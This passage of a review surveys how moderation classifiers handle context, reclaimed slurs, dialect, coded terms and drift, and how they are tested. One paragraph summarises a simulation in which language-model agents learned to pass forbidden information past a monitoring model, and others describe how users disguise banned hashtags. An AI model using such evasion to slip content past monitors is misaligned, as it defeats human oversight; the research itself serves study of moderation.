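The researchers then trained classifiers on a larger collection and found no clear benefit from the parent comment. BERT's AUC was 0.76 without it and between 0.73 and 0.75 with it. Perspective API's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when they pasted the parent in front of the comment, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers suggest that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare for a classifier to learn from. Such comments were also too rare for a sensitive test, since only about 30 of the roughly 2,000 comments in each test set were toxic.

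A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), concluded that the benefit of context may show up only on posts that people rate differently after seeing the parent post. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which usernames, article titles or earlier comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which extra context made no difference or made detection worse. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), most systems still classify each comment alone.

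Newer language models can read a whole conversation, but they don't necessarily use it as people do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared seven of them with human raters on comments from news sites. When people saw the parent comment, they were 3.36 times as likely to rate a reply as toxic if the parent was toxic, up from 2.48 times when they didn't see it. For all seven models, seeing the parent comment weakened this link. One possible reason is that models rate a rude reply as milder when they compare it with a ruder comment.

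Yue also found that the models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth. Including the parent comment, which should have helped Haiku tell friendly replies from hostile ones, made this error larger.

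### Reclaimed slurs and the speaker's identity

Some members of a group targeted by a slur use it among themselves with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) swapped different slurs into 109 tweets by non-binary users and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results twice. The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% if the author did not.

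A control that uses only the text must classify a post the same way whether an insider or an outsider wrote it. Suppose a platform receives these posts equally often from both groups. For at least 67% of the texts, the control would be wrong about one group, because the post would be harmful from only one of them. Its error rate would be at least a third, however good the model. The real limit may differ a little, because the annotators were unsure about some posts and the two sets of judgements didn't cover exactly the same ones.

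Telling a model who wrote the post didn't solve the problem by itself. Llama 2 apparently needed examples to become more lenient with insiders, although the information alone could make it stricter with outsiders. For posts by insiders, its precision was 0.19 without that information, compared with about 0.16 for flagging every post. Adding a sentence that said the author was an insider left precision at 0.18. Four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.40, but recall fell from 0.90 to 0.78. For posts by outsiders, the sentence alone raised recall from 0.54 to 0.80.

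Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 posts that made the author's group membership clear, for example with the phrase "some of us". No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these posts, and the researchers conclude that the models couldn't use such clues. But the reported recall figures all fit a set with only 15 harmful posts, and F1 tends to be low when harm is that rare. The precision and recall figures imply that Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless posts among these, compared with about 70% in the full set, so it seems to have used the clues a little.

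In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (unrelated to de Kock and colleagues' study of extremist forums), Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. They asked members of the targeted groups whether they would want a moderation model to report each post if its author were an insider, and then if the author were an outsider. The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective API's score, where a smaller average gap means closer agreement. The models they tested are old. The table also shows how well annotators agreed on whether a use was reclaimed, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

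| Slur | Annotators' agreement | Gap from Perspective API, insider author | Gap, outsider author |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| F-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| N-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The classifier's scores for the n-word are consistent with assuming that the author isn't black. That assumption disadvantages black users who have reclaimed the word. But the annotators often disagreed, so even a control given the author's identity would have no single right answer to learn.

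#### How far prompts changed the verdicts

In *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026), Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to audit possible replacements for Perspective API. They tested four moderation systems and four general language models, most of them a couple of years old, such as GPT-4o. The correct label was the annotators' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the post's author was an insider.

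Agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a longer prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, so this result is more a reason not to use it on social media than a fair test of the model.

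Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within black communities, because kappa was near zero or negative on the n-word for nearly all of them. This conclusion may not hold, because the annotators agreed with each other no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed (see the table above). Even a system that read every post correctly might not match their majority vote.

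The longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The audit calls this steering, though it changes the input rather than the hidden states. F1 for reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and a smaller model, WildChat. The prompt couldn't change the outputs of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

ShieldGemma's result shows how a gain in F1 can mislead. When Chance and Chang added to the model's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. The model had mostly become more lenient, and an operator could have got a similar effect by raising the threshold.

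Chance and Chang argue that definitions changed how the general models justified their answers more than how they decided. The models repeated the prompt's vocabulary in their explanations even when they chose the opposite label. However, the longer prompt, unlike the basic one, also told the models to assume that the speaker was an insider, as the annotators had. This information may explain some of the improvement, and its absence may explain some of the poor results with the basic prompt. Testing the definitions and the speaker's identity separately would settle this.

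### Swearing and dialect as misleading cues

When a model lacks the context it needs, or doesn't use it, it may rely on surface features. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one such feature, swearing, in *Profanity as a cue*. They sorted English test sentences into four groups, hateful or not and profane or not. "The fucking train is late again", for example, counts as profane but harmless. They then removed or added swear words and checked how the verdicts of Perspective API, Llama Guard 3 and several general models changed.

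Masking the swear words in harmless sentences brought accuracy close to 100% for many models, so the swearing had caused most of the false alarms. Adding a swear word to the end of harmless sentences that had none greatly reduced accuracy. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy, and Llama Guard 3 was affected least.

Masking also made models miss more of the hateful profane sentences, with the largest effect on Perspective API. This evidence is weaker because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the masked word was sometimes what made the sentence hateful. Models also did poorly on hate without profanity, such as "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve", which is closer to the problem of coded language. Harm probes show the same pattern when they raise false alarms on alarming words.

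Dialect can also mislead a model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started with 17,479 tweets in African American English. A Gemini model translated each tweet into Standard American English and back, and six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3, the most consistent model, gave the original and the standard version different labels for 15% of tweets, and Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, did so for 53%.

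Some of that is instability, since Llama often changed its label even between the two African American English versions. The researchers therefore ran a separate comparison using only tweets that got the same label in both of those versions and had a back-translation that native speakers judged natural. Among these tweets, the standard version still got a different label in 13% to 48% of cases. The labels were for sentiment, so the results show that dialect alone can change a label, but not how often it would cause a false report of hate.

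The study also found the dialect in the hidden states. The mean difference between the hidden states for the African American English versions and the standard ones gave a steering vector, and adding it at four layers raised agreement between the labels by 0.04 to 0.14. A harm probe could pick up this direction if its harmful training examples contained more African American English than its harmless ones. A developer could try to prevent that by removing the dialect direction from the probe's weights, as directional ablation removes a direction from hidden states. Moving a text's hidden state along that direction would then leave its score unchanged. But dialect can also be evidence that the writer is an insider, which distinguishes many reclaimed uses from attacks, so a probe that ignored dialect might judge those posts less accurately.

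### Whether a control should know who is speaking

If a moderator treats every author of the same text alike, it will either remove harmless posts by insiders or leave up harmful ones by outsiders, which is the argument for giving it information about the speaker. Perspective API had no information about authors, and its scores for the n-word suited posts by outsiders. Dorn and colleagues' annotators changed their verdict on most posts according to who wrote them.

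Critics can answer that a platform would need to know a user's race, sexuality or gender identity, which are among the most private facts about a person. Dorn and colleagues note that classifying someone as transgender can endanger them if they conceal it. A platform could guess these traits instead of asking, but that amounts to profiling. The tweets in the African American English study came from a collection whose creators had inferred users' race from their location and social connections.

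Users could disclose their group membership, as the non-binary users in Dorn and colleagues' data did by listing their pronouns in their profiles. That removes the need to guess, but a hostile user could falsely claim membership to get lenient treatment, and a member who prefers privacy would still be treated as an outsider.

Another objection is that a model may use a person's identity where it has no bearing on meaning. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) told five models that a person from one group had told a joke to a person from another. They asked whether the speaker's intention was malicious, then swapped the two groups. They scored a malicious verdict as 1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1. For jokes that mentioned no identity, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average score was 0.77 higher when an able-bodied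 person told the joke to a disabled person than the other way round. For a white speaker and a black listener, the score was 0.13 to 0.47 higher than with the groups swapped, depending on the model.

Kim and colleagues' standard of fairness is that changing only a person's identity shouldn't change the output. Applied to reclaimed slurs, that standard would rule out the distinction that Dorn and colleagues' annotators drew. Supporters of using speaker information can reasonably reply that identity changes what a slur conveys but not what a joke about nothing in particular conveys. A system could use the speaker's identity only for wording whose meaning depends on it. This works for a known list of slurs, but for an unfamiliar code the system would first have to detect that the meaning depends on the speaker.

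Even when the speaker's group is known, it is also unclear whose judgement should count. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside a group rated content about black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but content about Asians as less toxic. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only in categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter and sending the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers would need some of the same private information, though for far fewer posts.

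The conversation and the forum's name often suggest what a community means by a word. They seem worth checking before a user's personal details because they are less intrusive, although membership of a small support group can itself reveal something private.

The risk to users is greater with dog whistles than with reclaimed slurs, because information about the speaker is mostly used to excuse a reclaimed slur but counts against the user when the phrase may be a dog whistle. A control that considered a phrase such as "big pharma" together with a user's contacts or past posts would catch more coded messages, but it would also penalise some people for who they know.

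## How codes change under moderation and how controls are kept current

A control can miss a code that came into use after the control's developers collected their examples, even if its input includes the speaker, the conversation and the date. Slang changes everywhere, but moderation gives people an extra reason to change it, because a blocked term no longer reaches its audience.

### Restriction and replacement

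When a platform restricts a term, for example by blocking searches for it, some users try replacements. Wording that people substitute to get past moderation software is popularly called "algospeak". Most replacements probably go unnoticed, but a few spread because other members of the community understand and copy them. Once moderators, journalists or researchers learn a replacement, the platform restricts it too, and users look for another.

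*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) traces this cycle through communities that promote eating disorders. In the 1990s and early 2000s, these communities ran their own web pages, which hosting companies took down after complaints from advocacy groups and press reports. Members moved to social media, where platforms searched for keywords and hashtags, and some users changed the spelling in response. When platforms blocked the new spellings too, users began using ordinary words as code, which a platform can't block without also blocking harmless posts. Block lists therefore push people towards the codes they handle worst, such as "cosmopolitan".

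A replacement code also has to make sense to its audience, so it can't move too far from what people already know. New members must be able to work it out or learn it from others, and the same clues and explanations help an attentive moderator understand it.

In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled this conflict with language-model agents that tried to pass information to each other while another model watched for forbidden topics. Over 50 rounds, the agents got better at both avoiding interruption and conveying the information. The two improvements aren't independent, because an interrupted conversation scored zero for information conveyed. The simulation shows how such a process can work but not how fast it runs on a platform, because a round doesn't correspond to any length of real time.

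### Hashtags on Instagram after 2012

The best field evidence comes from Instagram, which restricted some hashtags promoting eating disorders in about April 2012. In late 2014, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues collected 6.5 million posts dating back to January 2011. They identified 17 restricted tags and 672 variants of them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of these tags. Of those posts, 51% contained a variant but none of the original tags.

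Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's distance from the original by counting the letters a writer would have to insert, delete or replace. The two altered spellings in the paper's title have distances of 1 and 2.

| Distance from original | Different variants | Posts containing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The first row overstates how much of this was deliberate disguise. Two of the three most common variants at distance 1 were "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", ordinary words that differ by one letter from a restricted tag. The more distant variants are better evidence of disguise, and their share of posts grew the most after the restriction. The most common of them still left the original word easy to recognise, as we would expect if variants have to stay legible.

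The community's language changed mainly because newcomers arrived with newer spellings. The paper's regression estimates how the odds of a post containing a variant depend on the date, the time since the member's first post and the time until their last. Among members at the same stage of membership, the odds rose by about 0.5% a week, or 32% a year. But each member's own odds fell by about 11% a year as they stayed on. A moderator who collected examples only from long-standing accounts would therefore tend to find the new spellings late.

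Stewart and colleagues found no such rapid growth on Twitter over the same period. This makes Instagram's restriction the likely cause, although the two platforms differ in other ways. The sample may also exaggerate the switch, because Instagram had blocked searches for many of the original tags. The researchers collected posts through tags that still worked, so they could have missed posts that carried only a blocked tag.

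People probably had other reasons to use a variant besides avoiding the block. Posts with spellings further from the original got more likes, and the newcomers who used them tended to stay longer, so the spellings may also have marked people as members. That would help explain why a code can stay in use after the restriction that prompted it ends.

*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (Georgia Tech, 2016) summarises a study by Chancellor and colleagues, which found that posts with variant tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. Instagram's tag restrictions may not have caused this, since the people most committed to the subject may have been the most willing to learn new tags. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help, or having the search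 box suggest terms related to recovery. Either measure would also give users less reason to change their vocabulary, which would make the posts easier to find.

### Meaning that moves out of the text

Short videos let these communities communicate in ways that a text-based control can't read. Shaveet and colleagues describe a video of an empty bowl with the word "breakfast" on the screen and a slow song about wanting a perfect body. The picture, the word and the song are each harmless, but together they promote not eating. A language model given only the caption would have nothing harmful to represent in its hidden states.

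The associations also change with popular culture. Images of K-pop stars became much more common in such videos in the early 2020s, so a collection from a few years earlier would contain few examples. Research lags behind these changes because a study can take more than one or two years to go from idea to publication. Shaveet and colleagues' earlier dataset of TikTok videos covers only one year.

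One proposal is a continuously updated dataset. People recovering from eating disorders, who still come across the videos, would explain what the coded references mean, and clinicians would judge whether that meaning promotes disordered eating. Using both groups makes sense because neither could label the videos alone, but the method depends on people continuing to see material that may harm them. The proposal also doesn't measure how fast the codes change, so it gives no basis for deciding how often to update the dataset.

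### Which changes a fixed direction could survive

A new code can be a new word for an old meaning, such as an altered spelling, or an old word with a new meaning, such as "cosmopolitan" in the 1940s. Sometimes the vocabulary barely changes, but people attack a new target or respond to a new event. Each kind of change affects a probe or steering vector differently.

A new word for an old meaning is the easiest change for a control to handle if the model has learned the word. If the model hasn't learned it and the context gives no clue, the control can't catch it. The two-dimensional example shows why. After retraining on a code that put posts at (0.5, 3), the control had the direction (2.25, 1) and a threshold of about 4.03. Suppose users now replace that code with another word.

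| What the model makes of the new word | Hidden state | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the old code | (0.5, 3) | 4.125 | flagged |
| Something halfway to the old code | (0.25, 2) | 2.56 | passes |
| Nothing harmful | (0, 1) | 1 | passes |

The direction is the same in every row, and only the model's knowledge differs. A new spelling usually produces different tokens, so the model has to connect it to the old word using similar spellings from training or the surrounding words. If it doesn't make that connection, retraining the probe won't help.

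An old word with a new meaning is harder to catch because the word's usual associations can stay dominant in the model despite the context. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the usual order of the weekdays stayed dominant in this way. A fixed direction would probably miss such a code unless the rest of the post was hostile.

When only the target changes, most words keep their meanings, so a direction that represents hostility towards groups in general could still work if it was derived from examples covering many groups. If most of the harmful examples attacked one group, the direction would partly represent mentions of that group. Still, a new target can make a classifier less accurate. On hate from the pandemic, most of it open, Nejadgholi and colleagues' classifier trained on older tweets did worse than one trained on other pandemic tweets. Those were fine-tuned classifiers, and no published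 study appears to have tracked how well a fixed direction works through any of these changes.

### How much classifiers decay

Researchers often say that hate classifiers go out of date, but few measure it. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025) reviews more than 49 studies on predicting antisocial behaviour online and lists change over time among the field's unsolved problems.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. Toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, to 7.7% of all comments. About half of the 2017 test comments were toxic. If the same was true of the earlier ones, recall (the share of toxic comments caught) fell from about 87% to 84.5%.

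That decline is small, but it is little evidence of how the classifier handles codes. Civil Comments labels toxicity in general, much of which is rudeness that hardly changes from year to year. If a new code appeared in 1% of toxic comments and the classifier missed every one, its overall recall would fall by less than one point. An operator who watched only overall recall would see almost no change, even though the control had failed completely on the new code.

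A major event can cause a much larger loss. In Nejadgholi and colleagues' tests, the disadvantage of training on older tweets was about twice as large on mostly implicit pandemic hate as on mostly open hate. Their AUC figures aren't directly comparable with Xin and colleagues' recall, and the pandemic tweets also differed from the older ones in their targets and labels. Still, the results suggest that events between training and use matter more than the time elapsed, so updating on a fixed schedule could be wasteful in quiet periods and too slow after a major event.

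### Finding new terms

Someone has to notice a new code before anyone can collect examples of it. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, created a test of whether software can help. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in them, and has to find the rest. The known dog whistles come mostly from the Mendelsohn glossary. The score is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R, since a person would have to check every suggestion:

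F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Older methods look for words that occur in similar contexts to the known codes, or hide a known code in a sentence and have a model predict what else could fill the gap. Sasse and colleagues' system, EarShot, compares whole posts. It turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the post closest in meaning to each one containing a known code. In one version, a language model lists the dog whistles in the posts found this way. In the other, a hate classifier or language model discards the posts it classifies as harmless, then a keyword extractor picks terms from the rest. The table gives the best F₀.₅ for each approach, as a percentage.

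| Collection | Older methods | EarShot, language model lists codes | EarShot, filter and keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a code in every post | 5.91 | 23.29 | 14.55 |
| Gab, about 300,000 posts | 1.86 | 3.52 | 5.70 |
| Twitter, 7 million posts | 2.47 | 1.17 | 4.63 |

According to the paper's summary, the older methods all scored below 5% and EarShot gained 2 to 20 points. In its detailed results, however, one older method reached 5.91% and the gains were 2 to 17 points. The largest gain was on Reddit posts from Silent Signals. GPT-4 had already found a dog whistle in each of those posts, and no platform has a collection like that.

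The Twitter results give a better idea of the work involved. The version with a filter made 20 suggestions, of which about two were correct (10% precision, 1.5% recall). A reviewer could check those in minutes but would miss nearly all the coded terms. The version in which a language model listed the codes found 60% of the terms, but its more than 80 correct terms were among roughly 9,000 suggestions, a precision of 0.94%.

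EarShot's filter also brings back the weakness the search was meant to overcome. On Gab, EarShot found mainly explicit slurs, because the hate classifier kept the most openly abusive posts. It missed emoji and phrases with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve". It also tended to find older codes more easily than recent ones, which is a serious fault because the tool is meant to find new codes.

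The scores could be too high because the language models may have seen the glossary during training, so some "new" terms may have been familiar to them. The scores could also be too low, because a truly new code isn't in the glossary and would count as a mistake. People would have to check the unlisted suggestions to find out how many were real codes.

The method needs reviewers' time and expensive processors to run language models over many posts. Sasse and colleagues also warn that it could expose coded language that activists or marginalised groups use to protect themselves.

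After finding a coded term, the operator still needs examples of its coded and innocent uses to update a control. Proskurina and colleagues' prototypes worked nearly as well with 50 examples per class as with 500, so the number of examples needed may be manageable if the model already represents the difference between the two uses. Training a classifier directly on a few known codes may not work. Sasse and colleagues fine-tuned hate classifiers on posts containing the known codes and an equal number of random posts, and the classifiers flagged no posts.

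### Monitoring for drift and retraining

An operator can also watch for signs that a control has become less reliable. DriftGuard compares a new batch of comments with an older one and retrains the toxicity classifier if any of several measures crosses a threshold. One measure is how much the frequencies of short character sequences differ between the two batches. Others track the classifier's uncertainty and its toxicity scores. Two more rely on human labels, one for attacks on people's identities and one for toxic comments that the classifier missed.

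Xin and colleagues tested these measures on the 2017 comments from Civil Comments. They also trained a classifier on Jigsaw, a different set of toxic comments, and tested it on DynaHate, which includes hateful posts written specifically to fool classifiers. The table shows the change in each measure, marked "alert" where it crossed its threshold.

| Measure | Needs new human labels | Civil Comments, 2017 | DynaHate |
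|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in character sequences | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219, alert |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141, alert |
| Share of comments flagged | No | −0.001 | +0.165, alert |
| Rate of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033, alert | not available |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | +0.012, alert | +0.131, alert |

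Xin and colleagues conclude that a general measure of change in the text can miss changes that matter for safety. The Civil Comments result supports this, but its threshold of 0.30 was so high that even a switch to a different dataset didn't cross it, and a lower threshold might have caught more changes.

More seriously, the table also shows that on Civil Comments, none of the measures an operator could calculate without new labels triggered an alert. The only alerts came from measures that required people to have already labeled the new comments. On a live platform, labels arrive late if at all. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models, but didn't test them.

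When DriftGuard raises an alert, it retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples. Of these, 35% are toxic comments that the classifier scored low, 25% are identity attacks it was likely to miss, 25% are harmless comments it scored high, and 15% are comments it was unsure about. To save computation, DriftGuard trains only a small set of added weights and the final classification layer.

| Test | Update | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
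|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | about 22% |
| Civil Comments | 800 random examples | 85.0% | about 20% |
| Civil Comments | 800 selected examples | 87.8% | about 21% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | about 63% |
| DynaHate | 800 random examples | 81.7% | about 70% |
| DynaHate | 800 selected examples | 85.2% | about 71% |

The last column follows from the reported recall and accuracy. On Civil Comments, the selected examples produced a small improvement, since the classifier caught more toxic comments without flagging more harmless ones. On DynaHate, much of the gain came from flagging more posts, both hateful and harmless. Accuracy after the update was 60%, while flagging every post would have given about 55%. The paper also reports that missed toxic comments made up a smaller share of all comments after the random update than after the selected one. That conflicts with its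 recall figures, which were lower after the random update on the same test comments.

DriftGuard requires labels for more than the 800 examples, because it can't pick toxic comments with low scores until someone has labelled a larger pool. For DynaHate, that pool had 3,000 posts, half for choosing a new threshold and half for selecting training examples.

Retraining can also make a control worse at detecting a code that reviewers don't recognise. Suppose the classifier gives a coded post a high score, perhaps because similar posts were hateful, and a reviewer who doesn't know the code labels the post harmless. DriftGuard would treat the post as a false alarm and might select it for retraining, which would train the classifier to ignore the code. More labels would help only if the reviewers knew the community's language, which is why Shaveet and colleagues want people with direct experience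 to explain it.

DriftGuard retrains a complete classifier. An operator with a probe could retrain just the probe, which takes less compute and leaves the language model unchanged, but this can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Updating the language model could add that knowledge but would also change the hidden states that every existing probe and steering vector depends on. Tsatsos's probes mostly kept their ranking ability when DeepSeek trained the underlying models further, but they flagged many more safe prompts. An operator would therefore need to recheck the thresholds after each model update.

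### Looking up unfamiliar terms

A system can also search the web for a term when it appears, without any retraining. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GMP* with Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. Their benchmark tests whether a model can identify every kind of violation in a text and, in a separate part, whether it can apply a particular platform's rules.

| Measure | Without search | With search |
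|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 over 12 kinds of violation | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Average share of a text's violations found | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Harmless texts correctly passed | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Average F1 when applying platform rules | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Every measure improved slightly, but the searches also added fees and delays. Dong and colleagues advise against using them for large-scale, real-time moderation. They credit the gain to a better understanding of new slang and recent events, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Most of the texts came from existing public datasets, and a language model had merged some of the texts into longer ones, so few are likely to have contained codes that Kimi K2 had never seen. Search could be more useful for codes that are new to a model.

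Search fails on new codes that nobody outside the community has explained online. The system also has to identify which words to look up, because searching for every word in every post would be far too slow. An odd spelling stands out, but "cosmopolitan" looks like an ordinary word, and a search for it would probably return its ordinary meaning first.

A glossary maintained by people would be faster than searching the web, and it could include ordinary words that a system wouldn't otherwise look up. Kruk and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, since GPT-4 separated coded from innocent uses with high precision when the prompt gave the covert meaning. An operator could also place the glossary's explanation before a post so that it influences the model's hidden states for the post. As with other added context, the probe's training examples should then include explanations, some of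 them paired with innocent uses. Otherwise the probe might learn to treat an explanation as a sign of harm.

A platform can also change its rules while the language stays the same. A probe then needs new labels, because its training examples were labelled under the old rules. A language model can instead be given the new rules in its prompt, but Dong and colleagues found that models often applied such rules poorly. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the rules for shopping reviews and 0.51 under those for live esports chat. Part of that difference may arise because the esports rules allow most insults, which leaves fewer violations to find. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61, a slightly larger gain than web search had given Kimi K2 on the same task.

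## How to test a control on coded and shifting harm

A list of banned words would score very well on a test made up of slurs and recipes. To find out whether a control responds to meaning, the tester has to vary wording and meaning separately. This gives four kinds of post, because a post with alarming words and a post with ordinary words can each be harmful or harmless. The table shows invented results for three controls, as the share of posts each one flagged.

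| The control responds to | Threats containing a slur | Questions about killing a Python process | "Cosmopolitan" as a code | "Cosmopolitan" in a guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | 95% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Known coded terms, in any sense | 95% | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Meaning | 95% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

All three controls catch open hate equally well. The control that responds to known coded terms also has high recall on coded hate, and only the guidebook column shows that it would flag travel writing.

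These figures are informative only if nothing besides meaning separates the harmful posts from the harmless ones. Each coded term should appear equally often in both senses, so that its presence doesn't predict harm. The two kinds of post should also come from similar sources where possible. If all the harmful posts come from a forum and all the harmless ones from guidebooks, a probe can succeed by recognising forum posts. Coded posts that also contain open insults need a separate score, because a control may flag them for the insult alone.

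An average over the four cells, or over all harmful posts, can hide a complete failure on codes. Suppose a test has 900 openly hateful posts and 100 coded ones, and a control catches 95% of the open hate and 30% of the coded hate. It catches 855 + 30 = 885 posts, so its overall recall is 88.5%. An update that caught all the open hate would raise overall recall to 93%, while one that doubled recall on coded hate would raise it only to 91.5%, so an operator who compared them by overall recall would choose the update that didn't improve detection of codes.

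### Functional tests

Within each cell, a tester can check particular skills one at a time. Software engineers call this functional testing, and *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to hate speech. It tests 29 skills, selected from 59 candidates that came from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants".

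Most of the test sentences come from templates with a gap for a group's name or a slur. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences. If fewer than four agreed with a sentence's intended label, the researchers removed that sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728.

A single score can miss failures on particular kinds of text. Two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, had almost the same macro-F1 on held-out tweets from their own collections (70.8 and 70.3). On HateCheck's sentences about disabled people, one was right 71.0% of the time and the other 37.1%. Perspective API correctly labeled 89.5% of HateCheck's hateful sentences but only 15.6% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. In the Silent Signals dataset, GPT-4 similarly mistook criticism of a coded meaning for a dog whistle.

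HateCheck does little to test for coded hate, because Röttger and colleagues left out anything that requires context beyond the sentence or lacks broad agreement on whether it is hateful, such as humour. Its test of implied hate uses sentences that name the target, such as "[a group] belong in a zoo". A control could therefore pass every test and still miss every dog whistle. Röttger and colleagues warn more generally that passing a test shows only that one particular weakness is absent.

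Later versions have added languages more than context. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, most with 27 tests, and drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that slang was the hardest for models. It kept a sentence only if all three annotators agreed on the label and none marked it as dependent on context. This filtering makes the labels reliable but removes much of the language that a test of coded harm needs.

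A tester can write functional tests for codes in the same style. For "cosmopolitan", they might look like this:

| Test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Coded use | "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", in an antisemitic thread | flag |
| Open equivalent | The same sentence with "Jewish" in place of the code | flag |
| Innocent use | "Trieste is a cosmopolitan port" | pass |
| Historical account | "*Pravda* accused the critics of rootless cosmopolitanism" | pass |
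| Objection | "Calling Jews cosmopolitans is an old slander" | pass |

Comparing a coded message with its open equivalent is useful because both have the same meaning. A control that flags only the open version has missed the code. If it flags neither, it may have missed the hostility altogether.

### Holding out terms, communities and dates

A good result on familiar codes doesn't show that a control will catch new ones. The tester therefore keeps some coded terms out of everything used to build the control, including the examples used to choose a layer or threshold. Sasse and colleagues showed how to split the terms when they tested software for finding dog whistles. They put every variant of a term on the same side of the split, so that the software couldn't get credit for finding the plural of a word it already had. They also balanced the two sides by the number of words in each term,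 since some methods handle long phrases badly.

The test should vary communities and dates in the same way. Changing one factor at a time shows which changes make the control fail, and changing them all together comes closest to real use.

| Kept out of the building data | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Some terms | Whether the control extends to codes that its builder didn't supply |
| One community | Whether it works on another group's topics and style |
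| Posts after a certain date | Whether it copes with new events and changed usage |
| All of these together | Whether it catches a new code in an unfamiliar place |

De Kock and colleagues' collection of posts from two extremist forums would suit such a test, because every post has a date and the collection runs to November 2024. But the forums differ in their targets and post lengths as well as their codes. The median post has 44 characters on Incels and 185 on Stormfront. If a probe built on one forum failed on the other, the tester would have to rule out the change of target and length before attributing the failure to the codes. Two forums that attack the same group would make a cleaner comparison.

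A probe may succeed on a term held out of its own training data because the code was already in the language model's training data. That is a fair test of the probe's direction, but it doesn't show how the control would handle a code that is new to the model. To test that, both the code and the posts must be newer than the model's training data.

#### Why yearly F1 scores can mislead

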